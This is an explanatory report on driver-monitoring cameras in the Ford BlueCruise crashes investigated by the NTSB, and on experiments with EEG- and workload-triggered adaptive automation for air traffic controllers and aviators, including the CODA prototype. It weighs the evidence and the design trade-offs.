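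The response to the warnings also failed, and a better camera would not fix that. The second San Antonio alert came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed roughly 125 metres to stop, so the alert was correct and early enough. The driver must have looked up, because the warnings did not escalate, but three seconds later he was looking at the centre screen again.

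Both of his alerts were the first step of the sequence. Although they came 21 seconds apart, the software handled the second lapse as if the first had not happened. The later steps, which end with the brakes, are for a driver who does not respond at all, so a driver who responds briefly every time never reaches them.

The alert 26 seconds before the Philadelphia crash may have made things worse. The NTSB believes that the driver probably held her phone where it would not set off alerts. If so, she may have learned from the alert to raise the phone into the camera's blind spot. The stored data cannot confirm this because they do not show what she was looking at when the alert sounded.

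### What the Board found and what Ford said

The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to over-reliance on the automation. The San Antonio driver declined through his lawyer to be interviewed, so the Board inferred his over-reliance from his pattern of glances and his evident familiarity with the system. It also cites several studies in which drivers looked away for longer, and did more unrelated things, with partial automation than without it. A driver looking for a charging station might study the screen too much in any car, but few people would take their eyes off the road for five seconds while steering the car themselves at 75 mph.

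The Board can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked Ford to:

- warn drivers about short glances away that add up over time;
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it;
- time the alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods as short as possible;
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and allow less speeding.

The Board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also wants those cars to record what their systems did and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the investigators. The Board repeated an earlier call for technology that detects alcohol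 impairment and can limit or prevent driving. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline that Congress had set for a rule on such technology.

Ford's spokesperson, quoted by ArcaMax, said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". The first statement is compatible with the Board's findings, because the Board objects to how Ford designed the system, not to a broken part. The second is misleading about San Antonio, where the person who had been drinking was in the stationary Honda. Police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

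Ford also promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It had updated BlueCruise since the crashes, but the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said both crashes would still have happened with the newer version, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations open at the time. In one, it was examining how the system handles stationary vehicles at motorway speed in the dark, and whether drivers can respond when it fails to handle them. Some owners had reported having to brake hard because the car unexpectedly failed to slow down. In September 2026, NHTSA also opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, after five crashes into stopped vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

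Meanwhile, Ford is extending what the automation does. *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* (Levin) describes a second-generation BlueCruise, announced in December 2026 for a pickup due in 2027. It will drive from the motorway entrance to the exit while the driver supervises. If it works well, drivers will face longer stretches of underload.

### European rules and tests

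The European Union requires new cars to warn drivers when they are drowsy or distracted. The distraction requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The system must monitor the driver's gaze and give warnings during both manual driving and partial automation. Ford's camera monitored drivers only while BlueCruise was engaged. The United States has no equivalent rule.

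Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives cars safety ratings, requires eye tracking for its top ratings. The NTSB compared Ford's 2022 system with the Euro NCAP protocol of October 2025:

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP, for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
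| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

It is unclear whether the European thresholds would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB puts the driver's time looking away at 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which seems well over the limit, but the stored data establish only about 10 seconds. Most of the first long look came before that period began.

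If each alert came after 5 seconds, as it should when a driver is looking at the centre screen, a 3-second limit would have moved the second alert from 8 seconds before impact to 10. The effect of the rule on repeated looks depends on what the driver did between the two alerts. If he watched the road for 2 seconds at any point, the count restarted, and the recorded looks after that add up to only 9 seconds by impact. If he did not, the count reached 10 seconds just as the actual second alert was sounding.

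The rule would have helped more if he was also glancing away during the seconds with no surviving gaze data, which is quite possible. But a driver who has not kept his eyes on the road after two chimes may not take a third more seriously. Stricter thresholds would probably help most with drivers who are less determined to look away.

The phone test is closer to what went wrong in Philadelphia. According to the NTSB, the phone positions it covers include 9 to 11 o'clock and 1 to 3 o'clock on the steering wheel. The Philadelphia driver seems to have held her phone at the very top of the wheel, between those two ranges. Unless the full test also covers that position, a car could pass and still fail to detect a phone held there.

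Stricter monitoring also has drawbacks. A driver joining a busy road has good reason to look over a shoulder or into a mirror several times in half a minute, and a system that counts those looks as distraction will annoy careful drivers or, as in the American mines, teach them not to look.

Independent ratings of complete systems are of limited help in weighing these drawbacks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tests how accurately monitors track the eyes and head and whether they detect a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals before the crashes exposed these gaps. The two organisations disagreed about some other cars.

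A staged test can show that a monitor recognises a particular behaviour, but not how many distracted minutes it misses, or how many false alerts it gives, in a month of ordinary driving. Warning counts from real roads are also hard to interpret. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers using a hands-on system received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. That rate could mean the monitor caught a great deal of misuse, or that the warnings did little to stop it.

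### The case for the camera

Many older cars with partial automation used a worse method, inferring attention only from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In the first fatal American crash involving partial automation, at Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla had been steering itself for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. A camera at least measures where the driver is looking, and the NTSB calls Ford's combination of the two methods an improvement.

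The warnings also have some effect. All three alerts in the two crashes ended at the first stage, so each one brought the driver's gaze back to the windscreen zone, if only briefly. If a driver collapses, the last step of the warning sequence can slow or stop a car that would otherwise continue at full speed.

The best evidence that such alerts change behaviour over time is still the fall in long eye closures among drivers in the Australian lorry fleet. But those drivers were steering for themselves, and the alarm warned them about drowsiness, which drivers usually want to fight off, whereas a driver reading a phone has chosen to look at it.

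Ford can also cite its record on the road. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, by Dnistran, reports that Ford's customers have driven a billion hands-free miles since 2021. By December 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes involving its partial automation to the regulator, three of them fatal. These numbers may make the system look safer than it is, because they cover motorways, which are safer than other roads, and Ford only reports the crashes it hears about. The NTSB concluded that the regulator's database is probably incomplete.

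A comparison between similar cars would be more convincing. The IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. Crash rates were no lower with partial automation. This result counts against the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a driver-monitoring camera.

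For BlueCruise, the useful comparison would be between hands-free and hands-on driving, both with the camera. Comparing cars with and without a camera would overstate the benefit, because the camera is what allows Ford to offer hands-free driving. If drivers pay less attention when their hands are free, they lose some of the safety that the camera provides.

### When the monitor is silent

Drivers learn from the absence of alerts as well as from the alerts themselves. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy described research by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in which to do other things. A driver who discovers that a quick glance at the road prevents an alert may come to believe that a glance is enough and that nothing is wrong as long as no alert sounds.

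The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this, since he had looked up after each chime and the car gave him no further sign in the last eight seconds that he was doing anything wrong.

The absence of alerts can also mislead people who read the data afterwards. In Philadelphia, the log showed no alert in the last 23 seconds before the crash, and the system classified the driver's gaze as on the windscreen for the last five. A police officer or an insurer with only that log could reasonably have concluded that she was watching the road and failed to react. Investigators tested whether a phone could cause the system to misclassify a driver's gaze, partly because the car had also saved one photograph, which showed the edge of a dark object just inside the frame.

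## Experiments in which a reading of the operator's state switches automation on

Ford's camera system could only warn the driver until the last step of its sequence, when the car braked. Adaptive automation goes beyond warnings by changing how much a machine does according to the situation or the operator's state. In its most ambitious form, software computes a score from the operator's brain activity and, when the score crosses a threshold, rearranges the screen or takes over a task without anyone confirming the score first.

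Working examples of adaptive automation are rare. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army, covers ten years of aviation research. Of the 133 papers retrieved in full, only 13 used a working application, and most of the others were reviews or design proposals. One of the 13 is an air traffic control experiment that covers every step from the electrode readings to the screen.

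### Twelve students and a screen that changed with their EEG

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested 12 students who were finishing three years of training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Each student handled simulated traffic in two 15-minute scenarios of similar difficulty. The software computed a workload score from the student's EEG in both scenarios, but the score could change the radar screen in only one of them. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five, and the analysis left out the transition in between.

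The system worked as follows:

1. Nine electrodes, at the front of the head and further back, recorded voltages 256 times a second.
2. Software subtracted eye blinks and cut the signal into two-second windows, starting a new one every eighth of a second. It discarded windows with jumps or drifts too large to come from the brain.
3. In each window, it measured theta waves at the front of the head and, at the parietal sites further back, alpha waves (roughly 8 to 12 Hz), which tend to weaken with effort.
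4. A linear classifier multiplied each measurement by a weight and added up the results, plus a constant.
5. The software averaged this sum over the last 30 seconds.
6. If the average was above the student's personal threshold, the screen changed. When it fell below the threshold, the screen changed back.

The weights came from two three-minute samples of traffic, one easy and one hard, which each student worked through beforehand. A program picked the measurement that best separated the two samples, then added others one at a time until further additions hardly improved the fit. Stopping early reduces the risk that the classifier fits quirks of those six minutes. The threshold was chosen as the best compromise between detecting hard windows and not flagging easy ones as hard. In cross-validation on the calibration data, the classifier was right 75% of the time on average.

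"High workload" therefore meant that the last half-minute looked more like the hard sample than the easy one. The procedure does not show that the hard sample overloaded anyone. The 30-second average keeps the screen from switching back and forth, but it also delays the switch. If the score jumps from a typical easy value to a typical hard one and the threshold lies halfway between them, the average takes about 15 seconds to cross the threshold.

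Experienced controllers and interface specialists had helped design what happened next:

| Part of the display | Score below the threshold | Score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | All alerts | Only critical alerts |
| Aircraft calling on the radio | No highlight | Blue label until the controller moves the mouse over it |
| Collision warning | Blinking colour | A moving box that shrinks around the label |
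| Aircraft that will not enter the sector | Shown | Hidden |

The paper's table lists "no alarms" at low workload. This is presumably a mistake, since the same table describes the ordinary interface as sending every alert.

### If the classifier is wrong at that moment

The blue label and the moving box do little harm if they appear at the wrong time, because they only draw a glance from the controller. The designers chose the box because it catches attention faster than blinking does, so there seems little reason to give a controller with a moderate workload the slower warning. Both changes could stay on all the time, without electrodes.

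The risk is different when the software hides information, because a controller who is coping well may be using spare capacity to look beyond the sector. A false reading of overload removes the aircraft there, along with the less urgent alerts, and the controller may not notice what has gone. The software must also predict that the hidden aircraft will stay out of the sector. If one turns unexpectedly, the software may restore it to the screen, but the controller then has to deal with an aircraft that nobody in the room has been watching. A missed overload does less damage, because the controller still has the ordinary screen.

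Suppose the 75% applies to both sensitivity and specificity, and the controller is overloaded 5% of the time, as in the earlier examples. Only 14% of the readings above the threshold would occur during actual overload. Hiding aircraft would be worthwhile only if the harm it prevents during overload is more than 6.3 times the harm of hiding them needlessly.

The real figure could be better or worse. The 75% describes single windows, and averaging them over 30 seconds cancels some random errors. But neighbouring calibration windows overlap almost completely, so the leakage described earlier may have inflated the 75%. Aricò and colleagues do not report how often the averaged score was right during the scenarios.

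### Faster responses, and a clock that would have done as well

| Comparison | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, heavy against light traffic | More in heavy traffic | 0.04 |
| Response times, aid against no aid | Faster with the aid | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX rating, aid against no aid | No significant difference | 0.068 |
| EEG score in heavy traffic, aid against no aid | Lower with the aid | 0.04 |
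| EEG score in light traffic, aid against no aid | No significant difference | 0.95 |
| EEG score without the aid, heavy against light traffic | Higher in heavy traffic | 0.03 |
| EEG score with the aid, heavy against light traffic | No significant difference | 0.65 |

The response times are the most useful result because they depend on neither the EEG nor the students' opinions. They combine seven interface actions, such as passing an aircraft to the next sector or displaying its route, and are adjusted for the number of aircraft each student handled. They measure how quickly students used the interface, but not whether the aircraft stayed safely apart.

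The questionnaire was a weaker test than it could have been, because students rated each scenario as a whole, including the light traffic, which would dilute any benefit in the minutes of heavy traffic. Even so, a *p* of 0.068 is not the confirmation claimed in the paper's discussion.

The EEG results are partly circular because the score that switched the aid on was also used to judge whether the aid worked. Hiding aircraft leaves less to look at, and that alone may strengthen alpha waves at the back of the head. The classifier could then register lower workload even if the student's job was no easier.

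All four significant results also have *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.045. Aricò and colleagues used the usual threshold of 0.05 for each test, but a strict correction for seven tests would require a *p* below about 0.007, far lower than any of these. That correction is harsh when results point in the same direction, as these do, but the evidence is still weak because it comes from only 12 people. Some of the researchers also worked for BrainSigns, a company spun off from their university, and hold a patent on the algorithm.

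The aid switched on more often in heavy traffic, which shows that the classifier was responding to something. But heavy traffic always came in the last five minutes, so a timer that switched the aid on at minute ten would have passed the same test.

### Was it the timing or the aid?

The students worked faster with the aid than without it. Any helpful aid would produce that result, whatever switched it on. To find out whether the EEG contributed anything, researchers have to give people the same aid under some other rule, and the choice of rule determines what they learn:

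| EEG-triggered aid does better than | What this would show |
|---|---|
| No aid | The aid helps |
| The same aid, always on | Switching it off at times helps |
| The same amount of aid at random times | The timing matters |
| The same aid at times set by another person's EEG | In identical traffic, the operator's own state matters |
| The same aid, switched on by a count of aircraft | The EEG is worth its cost |

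In a yoked control, another person's EEG switches the aid on. If one student's EEG triggers the aid at minutes 9 and 12, a partner also gets it at those times, whatever the partner's own EEG shows. Both receive the same amount of help and the same number of switches. If they also work the same traffic, the aid arrives in heavy traffic for both, so any advantage for the first student has to come from using that student's own EEG.

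Random timing is an easier baseline to beat. Much of the randomly timed aid comes in quiet periods, when it can't help, so aid triggered by a simple count of aircraft would probably do better too.

Experiments with either control also need a group with no aid, because badly timed switching can do harm. Earlier researchers reported that adaptive automation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and worsened it in between. In later simulator experiments with 120 people, workload stayed raised for a while after a task was handed from person to machine or back. If people with EEG-triggered aid outperform their yoked partners, this may be because the switching disrupted the partners rather than because the aid helped much.

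### The experiments that did control for timing

NASA built a closed loop from EEG to automation two decades before the Toulouse experiment. In 1995 Alan Pope and colleagues wanted to know which EEG measure best reflected a person's engagement in a task. Their best-known measure, the engagement index, is the strength of beta waves (faster waves, which tend to increase with alertness) divided by the combined strength of alpha and theta waves. A computer recalculated it every two seconds from the last 40 seconds of signal.

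When the engagement index fell, the computer gave a tracking task back to the person, and when it rose, the automation took over. Pope's group also ran the opposite rule, under which the automation took over when the index fell, which could leave the person even less engaged. If the index measures engagement, the first rule should keep it moving around a middle level and the second should push it towards an extreme. Comparing the two rules tests the measure without labelling anyone's state.

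*Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2000) describes three more tracking experiments, one of which compared recordings from three parts of the head. In *A Closed-Loop System for Examining Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel and colleagues had people do either one task or three at once. The researchers found that a loop driven by a person's own EEG could moderate engagement, and that it affected performance and the workload people reported as the number of tasks grew.

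These experiments had not separated the effect of good timing from that of frequent switching, so the NASA group ran a controlled experiment with 36 people in three groups. In the first group, each person's own EEG switched a tracking task between manual and automatic. The second group was yoked to the first, meaning it received the same switching sequences, and the third received random sequences. The first group tracked better and reported lower workload. *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task* also used yoked partners, but its participants watched for a green letter K for 40 minutes while the index changed the number of distracting items on the screen.

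The yoked experiment is better evidence for the timing than any of the Toulouse results, but its task, keeping a cursor on a target, was much less like control-room work.

Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, of the US Air Force's research laboratory, used a task closer to real work. Their volunteers supervised simulated drones while a neural network classified their workload from physiological signals in real time. The volunteers performed better when they received aid as the network detected high workload than when they received no aid or the same aid at random times. The gain was larger when the researchers set the task's difficulty separately for each operator than when they used a group average.

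So mistimed aid was worse than well-timed aid, which the Toulouse experiment could not show. It is still unclear whether the signals were needed. If the random aid often came during easy stretches, a trigger based only on mission difficulty might have worked just as well.

A later drone simulation added a comparison with operators who switched the automation on by hand. In the first session, they did slightly better than those whose physiological signals switched it on. Performance with the physiological trigger then rose, and by the third session it was the best. *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* calls this arrangement coadaptive because the person and the system adapt to each other. An experiment with one 15-minute scenario per condition, like the one in Toulouse, would miss any such learning.

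### What the Pentagon's programme promised

In the 2000s DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to turn these ideas into equipment. Its Augmented Cognition programme, later renamed Improving Warfighter Information Intake under Stress, funded prototypes for soldiers, ship crews and drone operators. One design combined gauges of engagement, arousal, stress and the brain's response to events into a single profile. A second piece of software then used the profile to decide how to present information and which tasks to automate.

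The designers cited a raid in which this problem occurred. A commander missed radio messages about a change of plan until another commander physically grabbed him. When he then radioed his own troops, they did not respond either.

Evidence that the equipment solved such problems is harder to find. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed Martin had received $650,000 to demonstrate an interface that could let operators handle 25% more drones without extra errors. The demonstration had not yet taken place, so the 25% was a goal rather than a measured gain. *Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment* had five people identify contacts in a simulated naval command centre. Aricò and colleagues list it among studies in which automation reduced workload, but according to its abstract it is "a first step towards a closed-loop system".

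### Giving work back to inattentive controllers

Several members of the Toulouse team then built a system that does the opposite, reducing automation when a controller's vigilance falls (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019, *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*). They were worried that controllers who only supervise automation would stop paying attention.

The researchers tested the system on 14 professional Italian controllers, who supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport for 45 minutes with it and 45 minutes without it. At full automation, the software guided the aircraft and resolved conflicts by itself. Every five minutes, the system checked the controller's EEG. If it had mostly indicated low vigilance, the controller had to take over part of the work, including resolving conflicts, and answer questions about the traffic. The sector also grew. To help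 the controller, the screen highlighted predicted conflicts and any aircraft the controller had neglected to look at.

A false reading here gives an alert controller some unnecessary work, which is tolerable. A correct reading is more troubling, because the software stops resolving conflicts just after it detects that the controller is not paying attention. That may suit a bored controller but not a drowsy one, and stronger alpha and theta waves can accompany either state.

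The labels cannot separate high vigilance from low because they depend only on time. In a monotonous 15-minute calibration, the first five minutes counted as high vigilance and the last five as low. The classifier therefore learned to tell early data from late data, and signal changes from a drying electrode could have helped it do so as much as a loss of attention.

| | Fixed full automation | Automation adapted to the EEG | *p* |
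|---|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.03 |
| NASA-TLX rating | 38 | 43 | Not significant |

Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner when the automation adapted (*p* = 0.045), which is encouraging because this measure doesn't rely on the EEG. The fall in fixation rate is less persuasive. Di Flumeri and colleagues had chosen the rate as a sign of activity "and therefore vigilance", so a fall should have counted against the system. They interpreted it as more careful looking, which is possible, but the fixation rate can't test the system if a rise and a fall would both count as support.

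The researchers could not measure how well the controllers worked, because under full automation the controllers had almost nothing to do. They also acknowledge that they did not run the proper check, a scenario with the same changes at random times. Controllers with more to do will usually be more alert, so a timetable that gave them manual control for five minutes in every fifteen might have had the same effect.

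The hardware could become simpler. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) distinguished levels of vigilance in ten professional controllers with up to 84% accuracy, which fell only slightly when they reduced the number of electrodes to two.

### Triggers other than brain activity

Air-Guardian, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2023, compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the camera image that most influence its own neural network. The pilot flies as long as the two roughly match, but if they diverge, the system intervenes and can take control. The researchers tested it in simulated aeroplane flight and on a small quadrotor.

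This trigger is appealing because it needs no label for overload, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the pilot's gaze or the network's focus is in the wrong place. A pilot who has spotted another aircraft that the network missed will also cause a mismatch, and that is an especially bad time to take the controls away. A match doesn't prove that the pilot is paying attention either, and Ford's camera had the same limitation.

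Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 experiments that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. On average, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, which would put a typical person using it ahead of roughly 64% of people without it. Reported workload fell by about half a standard deviation. Triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest gains, followed by triggers based on events. Triggers based on poor performance, which some operators seem to take as a reprimand, gave the smallest and least consistent gains.

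This ranking is weak evidence for EEG and eye tracking because it compares experiments that differed in their tasks and aids as well as their triggers. The pooled studies also had to include only a comparison with fixed automation or manual control, not with the same aid switched on at other times. Some results also contradict the ranking. In one simulation of several uncrewed vehicles, an aid that came on when a person's detection of changes fell below a threshold improved detection and reduced workload more than fixed automation did, without any sensors on the body.

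### Who makes the switch

The US Army's latest experiment studied how the handover should happen, rather than when to help. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues say that turning noisy physiological signals into usable triggers is currently technically infeasible. They instead used a model of task demand, which held a workload value for each of 192 combinations of tasks. The model used these values to estimate workload over the past 10 seconds and the next five.

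Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation: they watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a target centred and balanced fuel tanks. When estimated workload rose above an upper threshold, the system chose the task whose automation would reduce it most. When estimated workload fell below a lower threshold, the system chose an automated task to return to the aviator. In half of the ten-minute blocks, the system made the change itself. In the other half, it only coloured a switch on the screen, and the aviator decided whether to make the change.

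| Average over both display types | Aviator decides | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Perception of current readings (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Score on the radio task (0 to 100) | 69 | 44 |
| NASA-TLX rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 |

Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the decision themselves, and making it did not noticeably add to their workload. Part of the difference in understanding may come from the test, because one question asked which tasks had been automated in the last round, which is easier to answer for someone who controlled the automation. This advantage does not explain the radio scores as easily.

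Vogl and colleagues also conclude that aviators trusted the automation more when they controlled it. The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference, and the conclusion rests mainly on the finding that aviators who controlled the automation spent less time looking at the tasks they had handed over. But the automation was built to score only about 80% on most tasks, so looking away from it may be a sign of automation bias instead of well-placed trust.

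The experiment also varied how much the system explained. In half of the blocks, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a switch. The report concludes that the panel raised workload and recommends hiding it during demanding flight. In its table of averages, however, multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it. The score for predicting what would happen next was 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it, but comprehension was somewhat worse with the panel. Unless the table contains an error, the case for hiding the panel is weak.

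When a classifier is often wrong, requiring the operator's consent has an advantage this experiment did not test, because an operator who is coping can ignore a mistaken suggestion. It also has a drawback. In an older experiment from the NASA line of work, half of the participants could press a button for ten seconds of automation, while yoked partners received the same help without asking. The participants with the button managed resources less well than their partners and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed it most often were also worse at tracking. They may have asked for help because they were struggling, but deciding when to ask was also an extra task.

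## CODA, an air traffic system that forecasts workload and offers to take flights

A system that forecasts workload can offer help while the operator still has time to consider it. The European project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) built and tested a prototype for air traffic controllers between September 2023 and February 2026. The prototype forecasts a controller's workload and proposes flights for an AI to handle. SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, funded CODA as exploratory research, and the prototype is far from use in live traffic.

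### From a traffic forecast to an offer

Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, and the project's other publications describe five steps:

1. Software forecasts the traffic in the controller's sector, the block of airspace that the controller is responsible for.
2. A task model forecasts what the controller will have to do, such as answering an aircraft's first call or passing it to the next sector.
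3. A psychological model turns the expected tasks into forecasts of workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance.
4. An EEG headset and a skin sensor measure the controller's present state. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the programme, also intended these readings to validate the forecasts.
5. An adaptation strategy weighs the traffic, tasks and mental states, and selects flights for the AI.

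According to CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out*, the first task-forecasting model learned from past flights, radar data and records of controllers' tasks, and tried to list the coming tasks in order. It had too little data, and CODA's *ATCO Tasks prediction model* (2025) judged the results "not good enough". The less ambitious replacement estimates how likely each type of task is in the next few minutes and adds up the expected number across all flights.

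Suppose each of twelve flights has a 25% chance of needing a new altitude in the next five minutes. The forecast is three altitude changes, but if the flights are independent, there is about a 5% chance of six or more. The total also doesn't show whether the changes will come one at a time or all in the same minute, which strongly affects the risk of overload.

*A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) explains the psychological model, which compares the mental resources a task demands with those the controller has available. Demand depends partly on how well the traffic fits the shortcuts controllers use. They treat aircraft on a standard route as a stream, watch the few points where trouble tends to occur, and group aircraft that belong together. A flight that fits none of these patterns takes more thought. Available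 resources decline with time on the task, but stress temporarily increases them.

The model uses psychological terms but mostly forecasts the demands of the work. It deliberately leaves out sleep loss, time awake and time of day, so it would make the same forecast for a controller who slept eight hours and one who slept four, if both had the same traffic and had been working equally long. Only CODA's sensors could detect the difference between the two controllers.

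### How the rules combine traffic and mental state

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules for when CODA should help. The rules use ratings of low (1), medium (2) or high (3) for traffic, task load and the controller's need for support, both now and in the forecast. The score for each factor is a weighted average of its present and forecast ratings. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic in the forecast give a traffic score of 2.5.

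The assistant acts on the highest of the three scores. When that score stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant starts to recommend transfers. Above a higher threshold, the assistant starts the transfers itself. The thresholds for reducing its help are lower, so a score that hovers near the limit doesn't keep switching the assistant on and off.

Automatic transfers also require a high-confidence estimate of the controller's mental state, but the rule applies whatever that state is. Heavy traffic could therefore trigger automatic transfers even when the estimate shows, with high confidence, that the controller has ample spare capacity. If an electrode slips during a traffic peak, confidence in the estimate falls and the assistant goes back to asking for approval, which protects the controller's authority but adds decisions at the busiest time.

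### Approving flights or taking them back

The prototype that controllers tried was simpler and dealt only with whole flights. It had two settings:

| | Approval | Automatic assignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller has to do | Read and answer each proposal | Notice each transfer and reverse the wrong ones |
| If the controller is too busy to respond | The controller keeps the flight and gets no help | The AI gets the flight, perhaps without the controller noticing |
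| Cost of a mistaken choice of flight | A moment to decline it | Taking back a flight that the AI may already be handling |

Asking the controller to approve a proposal works best when the forecast is early. Five minutes before a peak, the controller can probably spare a moment to consider it. During the peak, the controller also has radio calls to handle, and ignoring the proposal means getting no help when it is most needed.

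Automatic assignment avoids that problem, but it needs a more reliable forecast because mistakes are harder to reverse. The controller also has to judge whether each transfer fits a plan that isn't in the software. For example, Veyrié and colleagues describe controllers who deliberately delay an instruction so they can still choose how to order the aircraft.

An early design gave controllers five seconds to veto a transfer. A radio exchange can take longer, so the time could run out while the controller was still talking to a pilot. Controllers called five seconds "much too short" and preferred 10 or 15. They also wanted to be able to take back any task that CODA had not yet started.

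Bonelli does not report separate results for the two settings. The Army experiment, in which aviators understood the situation better when they made the decision themselves, is more direct evidence on this choice.

### The final simulation in Madrid

From 17 to 21 March 2025, four controllers handled simulated traffic in Madrid while other people played the pilots over the radio. Yellow circles marked the flights that the AI was handling. Traffic rose gradually in one scenario, fell gradually in another, and peaked sharply twice in a third, with medium traffic between the peaks. The researchers measured mental states with sensors, and trust, acceptance and awareness of the situation with questionnaires. They took the aircraft's paths, safety data and the number of instructions from system logs.

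The workload and fatigue forecasts "aligned reasonably well with expectations", in Bonelli's words. That is a looser standard than agreement with measured states. The forecasts of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. The main results for people and traffic were:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close) at peak traffic | Fewer |
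| Safety in normal conditions | Maintained |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Stress and fatigue | Lower |
| Vigilance and awareness of the situation | Higher |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Number of flights handled, and cost efficiency | No measurable change |

Bonelli gives the direction of these changes but not their size. The project's publications are also inconsistent about workload. CODA's website lists workload among the improvements reported in the project's final report, deliverable D6.3. That report also covers an earlier workshop and a small simulation, which may explain the difference. Bonelli's statement is safer to use for the Madrid exercise because it is more specific.

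Four people are too few to settle the question. If CODA had no effect and each controller's workload was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. A test based only on direction therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold, even if workload fell for all four. A paired *t*-test, which also uses the size of each change, would be significant only if the average change were at least about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the four changes. CODA could have reduced workload by a useful amount, or increased it, without producing a significant result.

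Four controllers are also too few to rule out a widespread problem. Even if none of them had a serious problem with the system, the data would be compatible with up to 53% of all controllers having one, at 95% confidence. The four were not a random sample either, since they came through IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, which was a partner in the project.

A test this small can still show that the parts work together and that professionals can use them. It can also reveal problems, because even one controller having to keep checking the AI's flights shows that this can happen.

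The fall in conflicts is the most promising result because it is a change in the traffic rather than in EEG or opinions. But Bonelli reports no comparison with the same AI left on permanently or switched on by a timer, so the fall is not evidence that forecasting the controller's mental state helped.

### The cost of watching the AI

Bonelli gives two reasons why workload did not change significantly. Controllers were still learning to use the system, and they had to monitor the flights the AI was managing. Practice should reduce the effort of learning, but some monitoring will remain as long as the controller is responsible for those flights.

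For one flight, the attention saved is

time to handle it − time to watch the AI handle it − time to decide on the transfer.

Suppose a flight normally takes 60 seconds of the controller's attention, and deciding whether to transfer it to the AI takes 10. If watching the AI handle the flight takes 20 seconds, the transfer saves 30, and five such transfers save two and a half minutes. If watching takes 50 seconds, the transfer saves no time. A less reliable AI needs more watching, so its mistakes reduce the benefit even when the controller catches every one.

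Controllers could save more time by not watching the AI, but then they would miss its errors and need longer to take a flight back. Marsman, Lingam and colleagues address this risk in one of the project's guidelines. They write in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* that the assistant must not take over so much that the controller could not handle everything safely if the assistant failed.

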